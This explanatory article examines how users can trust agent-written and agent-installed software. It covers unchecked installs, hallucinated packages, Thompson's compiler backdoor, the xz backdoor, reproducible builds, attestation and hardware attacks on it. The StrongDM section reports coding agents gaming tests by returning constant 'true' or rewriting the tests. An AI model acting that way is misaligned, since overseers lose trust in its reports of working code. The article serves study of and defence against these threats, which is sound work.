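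In 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), all with Claude Sonnet 5, the assistant opened one of these files before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so a forged one worked as well as a real one. Shan also ran 194 trials with other models, including Claude Fable 5, which cost about ten times as much per trial as Sonnet. The assistant opened a file in one of those trials and verified nothing in any of them. Making assistants request approval before each command did not help either, but a script granted every request, so no human had a chance to object.

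The assistants' task was only to install the software, and they might do better if someone told them to verify it first. They also have little to check. Shan's earlier count of 30 research projects found that two published signed releases and one had an attestation.

Shan concludes that the check belongs in the program that runs the assistant. It could also go into the package installer or the registry. SLSA suggests, for example, that a registry could reject any upload not built from the project's official repository. Building the check into these tools seems more promising than training models to be careful, because comparing a hash and an identity takes no judgement and ordinary software can do it every time.

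### Packages that an AI invented

Even a strict check requires knowing which source to expect, and an AI may name a package that has never existed. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured this in 2024 by having 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The rates are probably lower for current models.

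An invented package name is usually harmless, because the installation fails and the agent tries something else. It becomes dangerous if an attacker has registered the name. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called "huggingface-cli", and uploaded an empty package under that name as a demonstration. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

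An agent building the zip library could pick up a malicious decompression package in this way. Provenance would not expose it, because the attacker can build the package from a public repository and sign it correctly. Comparing it with earlier releases would not expose it either, since the attacker made those too. Refusing very new packages would help only against impatient attackers. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, so an attacker can register a likely name and wait until the package is no longer new.

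## How can anyone tell that a program was built from the source it claims?

Even with a valid provenance record, users have to trust that the build machine built the package from the named source and added nothing. In the TanStack attack, the records named the right repository, but the packages contained malware that was not in it. Anyone could have discovered this by rebuilding the packages from the repository and comparing them with the published ones.

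Rebuilding catches most tampering of this kind, but it fails if everyone who rebuilds the program uses the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, showed how someone could corrupt a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code.

### A backdoor that is in no source code

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how Thompson changed the C compiler to put a backdoor in Unix's login program. Whenever the compiler compiled the login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. The login program's source stayed the same, so reading it would not reveal the backdoor.

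Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so Thompson had to hide that too. He could do this because the C compiler is itself a C program, and programmers use the old version to compile the new one:

1. He added two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One detects the login program and inserts the backdoor. The other detects the compiler itself and inserts both pieces.
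2. He compiled this source with the ordinary compiler and installed the result.
3. He deleted both pieces from the source.

After that, even clean source code produced a backdoored compiler, because the installed compiler put the two pieces back every time.

The second piece has to insert its own text, so it stores that text as data and writes the data out twice, once as code and once as data for the next generation.

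The attack takes only 99 lines of code plus a 20-line script, according to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, asked Thompson for the original code that year and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix. The clean compiler produced a file of 10,724 bytes, and the backdoored one produced a file of 12,918 bytes from the same source. Thompson once let another group at Bell Labs copy his corrupted compiler. They noticed something was wrong only because a bug made the compiler grow when it compiled itself.

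Thompson concluded in 1984 that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Hardly anyone could meet that standard then, and nobody who uses agent-written software can meet it now.

### The xz backdoor

Real attackers have hidden malicious code in easier places. xz is a compression tool whose library many Linux systems use. Someone calling himself Jia Tan worked on the project for about three years and gained the right to publish its releases. In early 2024, he released two versions with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines through ssh, the standard program for remote login. ssh doesn't need xz, but Debian and Fedora had modified it to load a system library that loads xz's library.

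Distributions such as Debian and Fedora assemble thousands of packages into an operating system. Many of them built xz from its release archive, a file of source code that the maintainer prepares for each version, rather than directly from the public repository. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explains how the attacker exploited this. The malicious machine code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the instructions that extracted it and added it to the program were only in the release archive, so anyone who built xz from the repository got a clean program.

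Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the backdoor in xz Utils while investigating why ssh logins had become half a second slower. He reported it to the oss-sec mailing list on 29 March 2024 and pointed out that part of it was only in the release archives.

Distributions could compare each archive with the repository, but legitimate archives often differ from it too. Maintainers add pregenerated manuals and configuration scripts so that users don't need the tools that generate them. Some Debian developers suggested letting archives add files but not change any. Bachmeyer (2024), in *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor*, replied that xz would have passed this check because the altered file wasn't in the repository. Even if it had been, reviewers might have missed the malicious part. Adrian, in *New supply-chain security tool*, posted the file to a mailing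 list and challenged readers to find that part without looking up the answer.

Malka, a developer of the NixOS distribution, proposes comparing the finished programs. He built xz from the repository and from the malicious archive, and the two libraries were identical. The backdoor had stayed inactive because it was designed for Debian and Fedora and checked for a setting that NixOS doesn't use. When he turned that setting on, the library from the archive grew to 258 kilobytes, while the one from the repository was 210, and it contained an extra function known to belong to the backdoor. So the comparison works only if the programs are built under conditions that activate the malware.

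Repeating the build from the archive would not have exposed the backdoor. Builds of xz give the same result every time, so anyone who built from the bad archive under the same conditions would have got the same bad library. A rebuild is of little use until someone has established which source is the right one.

Matching a release to its source can be laborious. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps programmers make their builds repeatable, describes research by Yan Li and colleagues on 2,984 popular Python packages. Version labels were not enough to match 15% of the packages to their source, which would have left auditors with 10.3 million commits to examine. The researchers' tool matched files by content instead and reduced this to under 65,000.

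### Why two builds of the same source differ

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same output, bit for bit. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps as by far the most common obstacle, followed by the names of the folders where the build took place. Many tools write the current time or the folder's name into the files they produce. Builds can also differ because computers list a folder's files in different orders, or because the tools use random numbers. Some programs written in Rust deliberately include random bytes to defend against one kind of attack, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). This defence achieves little when everyone downloads the same compiled file, since an attacker can read the bytes there.

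Most of these differences are easy to remove once someone finds them. Programmers can, for example, sort the file list, use a fixed folder name, or set the standard variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives tools a fixed date to use instead of the current time. Fedora's *F43 Change Proposal* describes how such changes across the whole distribution made about 90% of its packages rebuild identically.

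Debian has gone further. For each package, it publishes a file listing the exact versions of the tools used in the original build. A server called a rebuilder installs those versions, builds the package again and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. In May 2026, Debian began to block packages from its next release if they were new and failed this test, or if they used to pass it and no longer did (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Levsen notes that the release team can still grant exceptions.

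Outside the distributions, rates are much lower. The table includes Levsen's figures for Debian, Fedora's figures for itself, and results from studies that Reproducible Builds (2026) and its later reports summarise. PyPI is the main registry for Python packages, and a Docker image bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

| Software | Share that rebuilds identically |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary PC processors | 97.2% |
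| Debian's current release, for the same processors | 95.6% |
| Nix, over 80,000 packages | Over 90% |
| Fedora in 2025 | About 90% |
| Popular PyPI packages, with two different rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker images from public repositories | 2.7% |

The Docker figure leaves out the 44% of sampled repositories that produced no image at all. Changing the build settings raised the Docker figure to about 21%. For PyPI, Jens Dietrich and colleagues wrote a program that ignores harmless differences between packages. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. Ignoring these differences makes the check useful for many more packages, but users have to trust the program's rules about which differences are harmless.

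Coding agents get many of their dependencies from registries like PyPI, where rebuilding is least reliable. If someone published the zip library there as a Python package and a rebuild didn't match it, the cause would probably be something harmless, such as a stray timestamp.

### What matching rebuilds prove

If three organisations rebuild a Debian package and all get the file that Debian distributes, anyone who tampered with that file on Debian's build machine must also have tampered with all three rebuilds in the same way. Users therefore no longer depend on one machine or its administrator. Levsen, who runs Debian's main rebuilder, asks others to set up their own so that nobody has to trust him. By May 2026, Debian had five or six rebuilders, Arch Linux had about five and Fedora had one.

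A mismatch is harder to interpret, because when many packages differ for harmless reasons, one that differs because of malware doesn't stand out. On a computer that Levsen used as an example, over 97% of the 2,268 installed packages rebuilt identically, but a single malicious package among the 60 that didn't could take over the machine.

Rebuilding also gets harder with time. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, confirms that many of its apps rebuild identically when they first appear. Denise Nanni and colleagues later tried to rebuild 18,904 of these confirmed versions. They built 83%, and 94% of those were still identical. Most failures happened because a dependency was no longer available.

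If the zip library rebuilds identically on several independent machines, the developer of the email app knows that the package contains what its published source produces with those tools. The rebuild doesn't show whether the source includes the "../" check, but someone could look for it there and be confident that what they find applies to the installed file.

Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus have tried to let users verify a program without rebuilding it. They run the compiler inside a virtual machine that also produces a cryptographic proof that this compiler made this output from this source. Users then only need to check the proof.

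But neither method checks the compiler. Rebuilders have to install the same compiler version as the original builder, or their files won't match. If that compiler contained Thompson's backdoor, every rebuilder would produce the same backdoored program, and all the hashes would match.

### Checking one compiler with another

In 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed the idea and proved, under stated assumptions, that it works. He tested it on version 3.0.4 of GCC, a very widely used C compiler, with Intel's compiler icc 11.0 as the second:

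1. He compiled GCC's source with Intel's compiler. This produced a new GCC executable whose machine instructions differed from those of the GCC under test.
2. He used the new GCC to compile GCC's source again.
3. He compared the result of the second compilation with the GCC under test. They matched bit for bit.

The executable from step 1 should do the same things as the GCC under test because they have the same source, even though two different compilers almost never produce the same machine instructions. They should therefore write the same output when given the same input, which in step 2 is GCC's own source. If the GCC under test had contained a backdoor like Thompson's, the file from step 2 would have lacked it, since the corrupted compiler had no part in making that file.

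Wheeler also tried the method on a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted using Thompson's technique. The files differed, and the difference immediately showed that the compiler checked for a login program.

The method works only if the second compiler can correctly compile the first one's source, including any unusual language features it uses. The compiler under test must always produce the same output from the same input. The computer and the program that compares the files must be trustworthy. Most importantly, the second compiler must not contain a backdoor that inserts the same malicious code into GCC, though it could be malicious in other ways without affecting the result.

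These conditions were hard to meet. Fedora had not recorded enough information for Wheeler to recreate its copy of GCC, so he had to build his own to test. Intel's compiler could not compile three versions of GCC newer than 3.0.4. Even with 3.0.4, the files did not match at first, partly because GCC's build instructions did not recompile one of its libraries. Wheeler also left the assembler and linker, the programs that turn GCC's output into a finished executable, out of the test, so a backdoor in either could have gone undetected.

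*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions one later use of the technique on a real compiler. Developers compiled GNU Mes, a small C compiler, on three distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical files. Wheeler considers this only limited evidence, because the distributions share many components and all three compilers were versions of GCC.

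He also gives an example of what the method would usually miss. In 2016, programmers found that Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding code to their programs to report on how the programs ran. A compiler can match its source and still do this if the source includes instructions for it, so someone also has to read the compiler's source.

Attackers rarely need a method as elaborate as Thompson's. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools. The security company FireEye estimated that the copy put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps. Checking the copy against Apple's signature would probably have prevented this.

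### Building everything from a tiny seed

Developers can also avoid relying on an existing compiler. They start from an executable small enough for a person to check byte by byte and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source. They use that tool to build the next one, and so on up to a modern compiler. Programmers call this bootstrapping. Malka describes a version from the Guix distribution that starts from a 357-byte executable, which is used to build a minimal assembler, then more complex assemblers, and eventually a C compiler.

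A backdoor like Thompson's can't exist only in a compiler's binary in such a chain, because each compiler is built from source that people can inspect. They must still trust the processor and operating system that run the seed. The Go language offers some of the same protection. Each version of its compiler can be built with an earlier one, back to a version written in C, so the compiler never has to compile itself. As research!rsc explains, anyone can repeat the whole sequence, though they need a C compiler to begin.

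Bootstrapping can also force developers to accept inputs they would rather avoid. NixOS developers usually prefer source taken directly from the repository, but they built xz from its release archive because building it from the repository requires autoconf, a tool that itself needs xz. The malicious version reached NixOS users this way, although the backdoor didn't work there.

### Compilers that come with a proof

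A compiler that nobody has tampered with may still translate correct source code into a program that does something else, and every rebuild will repeat the error exactly. Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling cannot find such errors, because they only check that the same process gives the same result.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly. Roughly, the proof shows that any program CompCert produces behaves only in ways that C allows for the source, provided the source doesn't break the rules of C. Heartbleed read past the end of a block of memory, which C leaves undefined, so the proof wouldn't cover a program with that flaw. If the zip library's source followed "../" out of the user's folder, the program CompCert produced from it would too.

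Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested how much such a proof helps in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran each compiled version. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, they reported more than 325 new bugs, including many in GCC and in LLVM, its main open-source rival.

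In CompCert, Csmith found six bugs that silently produced wrong programs, all in a part that the proof did not cover. One made the compiler treat −1 as a huge positive number, and so as larger than 1. Csmith also showed that the description of the PowerPC processor on which the proof relied left out a limit on the size of numbers in certain instructions. As a result, CompCert produced instructions that the processor does not have, and the assembler rejected them. The verified parts had none of the optimisation bugs that Csmith had found in every other compiler tested. After Leroy extended the proof to more of the compiler, Csmith found no more bugs that produced wrong programs in six years of processor time.

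This is strong evidence that the proof prevented real mistakes. The proof doesn't rule out Thompson's attack, because it is about CompCert's source code, which an ordinary compiler turns into the executable. The developers of CakeML, a verified compiler for another language, closed this gap by running the compiler on itself inside a proof assistant, which gave them a theorem about the compiler's machine code.

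Proving an entire compiler correct takes years. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed an alternative in 1998, called translation validation. After each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the output behaves like the source. Even a large, unreliable compiler can then be used, because a bad translation fails the check. Alive2, a translation validation tool for LLVM, has found dozens of bugs in that compiler's optimisations. However, the checking program may fail to find a proof even when the translation is correct, and programmers then have to investigate the alarm.

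These methods are still rare, even in projects that check agent-written code thoroughly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs and no person reviewed them. Before a component is accepted, a separate agent rebuilds it from a clean start and compares the executables bit for bit. But Philipp still lists the ordinary Rust compiler among the things users have to trust.

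### From the request to the source

All of these checks begin with source code. When a coding agent writes the source, they don't cover the earlier step from a person's request to the code. Nobody can check that step by repeating it, because a model often writes different code when given the same prompt again.

The main reason is that language models choose their words partly at random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. The software can easily remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token or by using a random number generator with a recorded starting value. Wheeler's method allows a compiler to use random numbers in the second way.

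Even then, the output can vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A company that runs a model processes many users' requests together, and the order of the additions may depend on how many requests are processed at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

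Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in 2025. They gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of additions no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change made the model roughly 60% slower.

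Repeating an agent's whole session would take much more. An agent reads web pages, runs tests and installs whatever version of a dependency is current that day, and any of these can change what it writes next. Someone would have to record all these inputs and supply them again in the same order, using the same version of the model and suitable hardware. Only the provider can run most leading models, and providers withdraw old versions.

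If someone did all this, a matching rerun would show that a particular model wrote the code from a particular set of inputs. The check would also expose changes falsely attributed to the model, such as the commits that the TanStack malware made. But for users willing to trust the model's provider, a signed record from that provider could support nearly the same claim with far less effort.

Rerunning the model could not show that the code does what the person asked. People can judge whether a compiler translated a C program correctly, and in CompCert's case prove it, because the C language has a definition that a request in English lacks. Comparing two models would not settle whether the code is correct the way comparing two compilers does, because both models could write acceptable libraries that behave differently.

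Deterministic generation would also repeat any mistake. If the agent failed to check file names or followed a prompt injection, an exact rerun would produce the same dangerous library, and the two copies would match.

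## Can a computer prove which software it is running?

Rebuilding a package only helps people who have a copy of it. If the zip library runs on a website's server, visitors have no file to hash. They could request the library's hash from the server, but an operator who had swapped the library could program the server to send the expected hash.

Remote attestation is meant to let a computer prove which software it is running. The computer's hardware signs a statement about which software the computer has loaded, using a secret key that the software can't read.

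### Recording what a computer loads

Many computers contain a security chip called a TPM (Trusted Platform Module). Its maker gives it a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip also has registers, small memory slots that each hold one value, here of 256 bits. Restarting the computer resets these registers. After that, software can change the ones used for start-up only through an operation called "extend":

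new value = SHA-256(old value joined to the component's hash)

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard loads a small program called a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and extends a register with the result before handing over control. If the register starts at R0 and the hashes of the bootloader and kernel are h1 and h2, the register goes through these values (‖ means "joined to"):

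R1 = SHA-256(R0 ‖ h1)

R2 = SHA-256(R1 ‖ h2)

Suppose an attacker has replaced the kernel. The bootloader hashes the malicious kernel before running it, so the register already holds the wrong value when the kernel starts. The kernel can extend the register again but can't undo earlier extensions. To reach R2, it would have to find an input that produces that value, which is as hard as finding a second file that matches a published checksum.

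One register can cover any number of components. The computer also keeps a log of the individual hashes in ordinary memory. The log needs no protection, because anyone can repeat the calculation from its entries, and the result won't match the register if someone has altered them.

Nothing hashes the first code that runs, so this code is part of the trusted computing base. Manufacturers often build it permanently into a chip to prevent tampering, but then they can't repair it. In June 2026, researchers at Paradigm Shift published a way to run their own code inside the permanent start-up code of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The attack requires physical access to the device, but The Hacker News reports that no software update can remove the flaw.

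Measured boot only records which software starts, so bad software can still run. A separate feature, secure boot, blocks software that lacks an approved signature.

### The challenge and the quote

To check a computer from a distance, a user's software goes through these steps:

1. It sends the computer a new random number.
2. The security chip signs that number together with the register values. Engineers call the signed statement a quote.
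3. The computer sends back the quote, the certificate for the chip's key and the log.
4. The user's software checks the certificate and signature, makes sure the random number is the one it sent, and compares the register values with the expected ones.

Without the random number, an attacker could save a quote from when the computer was running the right software and send it again later.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) divides the last step between two roles. A verifier evaluates the evidence, and a "relying party" decides what to do with the result. One verifier can therefore serve many users, who must also trust it.

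### Protecting a program from the owner of the machine

Measured boot is awkward for checking a cloud service. The registers cover the cloud provider's own firmware and operating system, so the user needs expected values for all of that. The chip also doesn't stop the provider's administrators from changing the library in memory after the computer has started.

Confidential computing deals with both problems by using the processor to shield some software from the rest of the machine. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud providers run many customers' virtual machines on one server under a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read and change all of them. *Mior* (2026) explains that SEV-SNP prevents this by encrypting each protected machine's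 memory and recording the owner of each part in a table.

The processor hashes the initial contents of the enclave or virtual machine and includes the hash, called the launch measurement, in the quote. The trusted computing base then no longer includes the hypervisor or the provider's administrators, at least in principle, but it still includes the processor, its firmware and everything inside the virtual machine.

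### Checking a service that unpacks archives

Suppose an email company runs the agent-written zip library in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server, and a customer wants to know whether the library is the published build. The company combines the library, its own program and an operating system into one image and starts the virtual machine from it. The customer's app sends a random number and receives a quote with the launch measurement.

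The app now has a valid hash, but it also needs an expected hash to compare it with. If the whole image is a reproducible build, anyone can build it from the published source and calculate that hash. The operating system must be reproducible too, since one stray timestamp anywhere in the image changes the hash. If the image isn't reproducible, the customer needs a list of approved hashes from somebody they trust, preferably in a public log.

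The measurement must also cover everything that the virtual machine runs. If the machine downloads the newest version of the library after it starts, the launch measurement is the same no matter which version it downloads.

Finally, the customer must be connected to the machine that produced the quote, because an impostor could pass on a genuine quote from another machine. Designers usually try to prevent this by tying the quote cryptographically to the connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying them together and found that all seven still let an attacker divert the customer's data to a compromised machine. The flaw affected real systems, including one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages.

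If everything works, the customer knows that the service started with the published build of the library, but not whether that build checks for "../".

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public, append-only log where the company records measurements of all the software its servers run. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in that log can read it. The programmer Simon Willison was most impressed by this part of the design because it makes Apple's promise of openness technically enforceable (Willison, 2024). To run a version that copied users' data, Apple would first have to list it publicly, or devices would not use it.

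Outsiders can download the software images and check that they match the log. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released a security guide and a virtual research lab for inspecting the system. But Apple has published the source code of only some components, so researchers mostly have to study compiled programs and can't rebuild the images to check whether they came from particular source code. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging it, so a bad version could be in use for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

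In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits pointed out a deeper limit: Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple certified a key that it kept outside the protected hardware, it could use that key to sign any measurement, and the user's device would accept it. Apple has an outside observer watch as it inspects servers and certifies their keys, but users can't repeat that check. The user's device, which checks the measurements, also runs Apple's software. The system therefore protects users well against a rogue employee or a secret software change, but much less well against Apple itself acting in bad faith.

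### After the software has loaded

A quote is evidence of what the computer loaded, but the software can change afterwards. Heartbleed let attackers read memory, and if the zip library has a similar bug that lets them write to it, a malicious archive could take over the running program. A quote produced a minute later would still contain the original launch measurement.

The owner of the server may be able to cause such a change even if the software has no bugs. In *StackWarp* (2026), Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues showed that someone controlling an AMD server could corrupt a running protected virtual machine by tampering with the pointer that a program uses to keep track of its current work. They used the attack to recover a secret key and to log in without the password. The attack depends on a common feature that lets one processor core run two tasks at once, and the researchers warn against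 leaving it on.

### Attacks with a small circuit board

Memory encryption is meant to make a server's memory unreadable even to someone who attaches probes to it. Since autumn 2025, researchers have defeated it four times using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. In each case the attacker had to open the server once and control its operating system or hypervisor. The costs below come from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025), and from the teams behind the two later attacks.

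| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under €50 | Read and change memory protected by Intel SGX |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Read secrets from Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Forge Intel SGX and TDX quotes, and steal signing keys from AMD SEV-SNP |
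| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Read memory protected by Intel TDX and forge its launch measurements |

These weaknesses result partly from a trade-off between the strength of memory protection and the amount of memory covered. The original SGX, for personal computers, could detect when someone put old data back into memory, but it protected only a limited amount. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that manufacturers gave up such protections as they raised the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte for servers. On those servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

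Chuang and colleagues used this to work out an Intel attestation key while the processor signed a single quote, on a server with all of Intel's security updates. With the key, they could sign quotes for any software on any computer, and they passed off unprotected AI programs as protected ones. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, although an earlier estimate had put the equipment for this type of attack at around $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a report that the attack takes three minutes.

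DDRop works because the processor can't tell whether encrypted data is current. The board drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted machine. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report for the backdoored machine. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier boards for this newer type of memory could only observe memory traffic, and had to slow the memory down to do so.

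The manufacturers mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) declined to list Battering RAM and WireTap in the public catalogue of security flaws, and recommended an optional integrity mode that gives some protection against Battering RAM. DDRop's forged measurement works even in that mode. Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD also ruled out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against another physical attack, which let researchers run code on AMD's security processor, although AMD considers that attack out of scope too.

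This position is consistent with the manufacturers' technical documents, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever owns the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a technician could install the board, or someone could hide it in a server before delivery.

### Knowing whose machine signed the quote

Guards and locked doors make these attacks harder, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out, but they protect only the servers behind them. An attacker can buy a similar server, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign quotes for software that supposedly runs in a guarded data centre. A user who accepts a quote from any genuine Intel processor would accept these quotes too.

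The user's software therefore needs to check whose machine signed the quote. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying the server's location or accepting only listed processors, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse the machines they run. Apple's devices already accept only servers that Apple has certified. All these measures require users to trust the owner of the hardware again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. Attestation is still useful when one company writes the software and another owns the servers. To secretly replace the zip library, the email company in the example would have to break the protection or get help from the cloud provider.

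Physical security does not stop attacks that need only software. In September 2026, *Mior* described how a malicious hypervisor could stop an AMD server from setting up its memory protections properly and then forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) had already shown how to extract the secret seed that one generation of AMD server processors uses to derive its attestation keys. AMD makes these keys depend on the firmware version so that users can reject reports from outdated machines. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for any version and make a vulnerable machine look fully updated. Installing the real update later would not make the seed secret again, so users would have to stop accepting reports from that processor.

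## Can tests and AI reviewers replace a human reader?

Signatures, rebuilds and attestation can show which software a computer is running, but not whether that software does what its users want. Human reviewers used to provide some evidence of whether it did by reading the code. Teams that no longer read the code rely on running the program many times and having AI models read it.

### StrongDM's software factory

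StrongDM has a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team started work in July 2025, and McCarthy, who co-founded the company, says its agents soon began to take shortcuts. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returns "true". It can also rewrite the test if the test is in the same repository as the code.

The team therefore turned to what it calls scenarios, each describing a user's task from beginning to end. It often keeps these outside the repository, where the coding agents can't see them. AI researchers similarly keep a holdout set of examples out of a model's training so that the model can't score well by memorising them.

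An AI model judges how each attempt at a scenario went. Much of StrongDM's software contains AI models, so the same scenario can go differently each time, and a simple pass or fail would mean little. The team instead calculates a "satisfaction" score, the share of all observed attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

The software manages people's permissions in services such as Slack and Okta. Running thousands of scenarios an hour on the real services would exceed their usage limits, and some tests would be dangerous. So the team had agents build imitations of six services. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The team also required the imitations to work with the usual code libraries for connecting to the real services. Simulated employees then constantly asked for access.

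Hidden scenarios make cheating harder, but less so if the agents learn which scenarios failed and try again, because each failure report reveals something about the hidden test. An imitation of Slack may also contain the same mistake as the product if agents misread the documentation the same way when building both. An average can also hide the most serious failures. For example, a satisfaction score of 99.9% would be terrible if the other 0.1% of attempts gave strangers administrator access.

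McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores and no count of the defects that reached customers, so his account shows that a company can work this way, but not how well the method works. The method is also expensive, since he recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Willison finds it much less interesting if it costs $20,000 a month per person.

### Code that suits this treatment

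In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a security-relevant parser whose code he rarely reads. It splits the text commands that people and AI agents give a computer into their parts. Netclaw, an AI assistant he also works on, uses the parser to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved. If the parser makes a mistake, Netclaw could run a command nobody approved.

Stannard thinks he can leave the code to agents because the parser has a narrow job, is easy to check, and gives him quick feedback. It only describes how a command is built, not whether the command is safe, and it stops with a warning when a command is too complex. After every change, Stannard reruns thousands of examples, which takes less than a minute. Because he also runs the main program that uses the parser, he learns about new mistakes within a day or two. He says that most software lacks these properties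 and that people should still read most AI-written code.

The zip library also has a narrow job and is easy to test. But many of Stannard's examples are commands that AI assistants wrote during ordinary work, while some of the archives that reach the email app will come from people trying to break it.

### The compiler that agents built

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Each agent chose a task, worked on it, merged its changes and started again. Carlini spent most of his time on the tests, because an agent will solve the wrong problem unless the program that checks its work is nearly perfect.

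When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test program that used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting system failed, the new compiler had miscompiled at least one of its files, and further tests narrowed down which. Different agents could then work on different bugs.

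The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections. But Carlini reports that it still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on a PC, and that its own assembler and linker had bugs. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation turned off. New features often broke old ones. He found the project exciting but was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally checked.

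Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, was harsher. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, he wrote that the compiler contains fixed values only to satisfy its tests and will not work well on other programs. Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, one of the compilers that the agents had imitated, called the project real progress in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) but doubted that it would generalise far beyond its tests.

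Regehr (2026) tested this. Someone had already tried the compiler on programs from Csmith, a random program generator that had exposed hundreds of bugs in other compilers, and from a similar tool called YARPGen. The compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr, whose research group made both tools, generated more programs, reduced each failing one to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler translated about 200,000 new programs from each tool without a detected mistake.

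De Moura was therefore right that the original compiler often failed outside its own tests. But it could be repaired, although Regehr had seen a real possibility that it was too closely fitted to those tests to fix.

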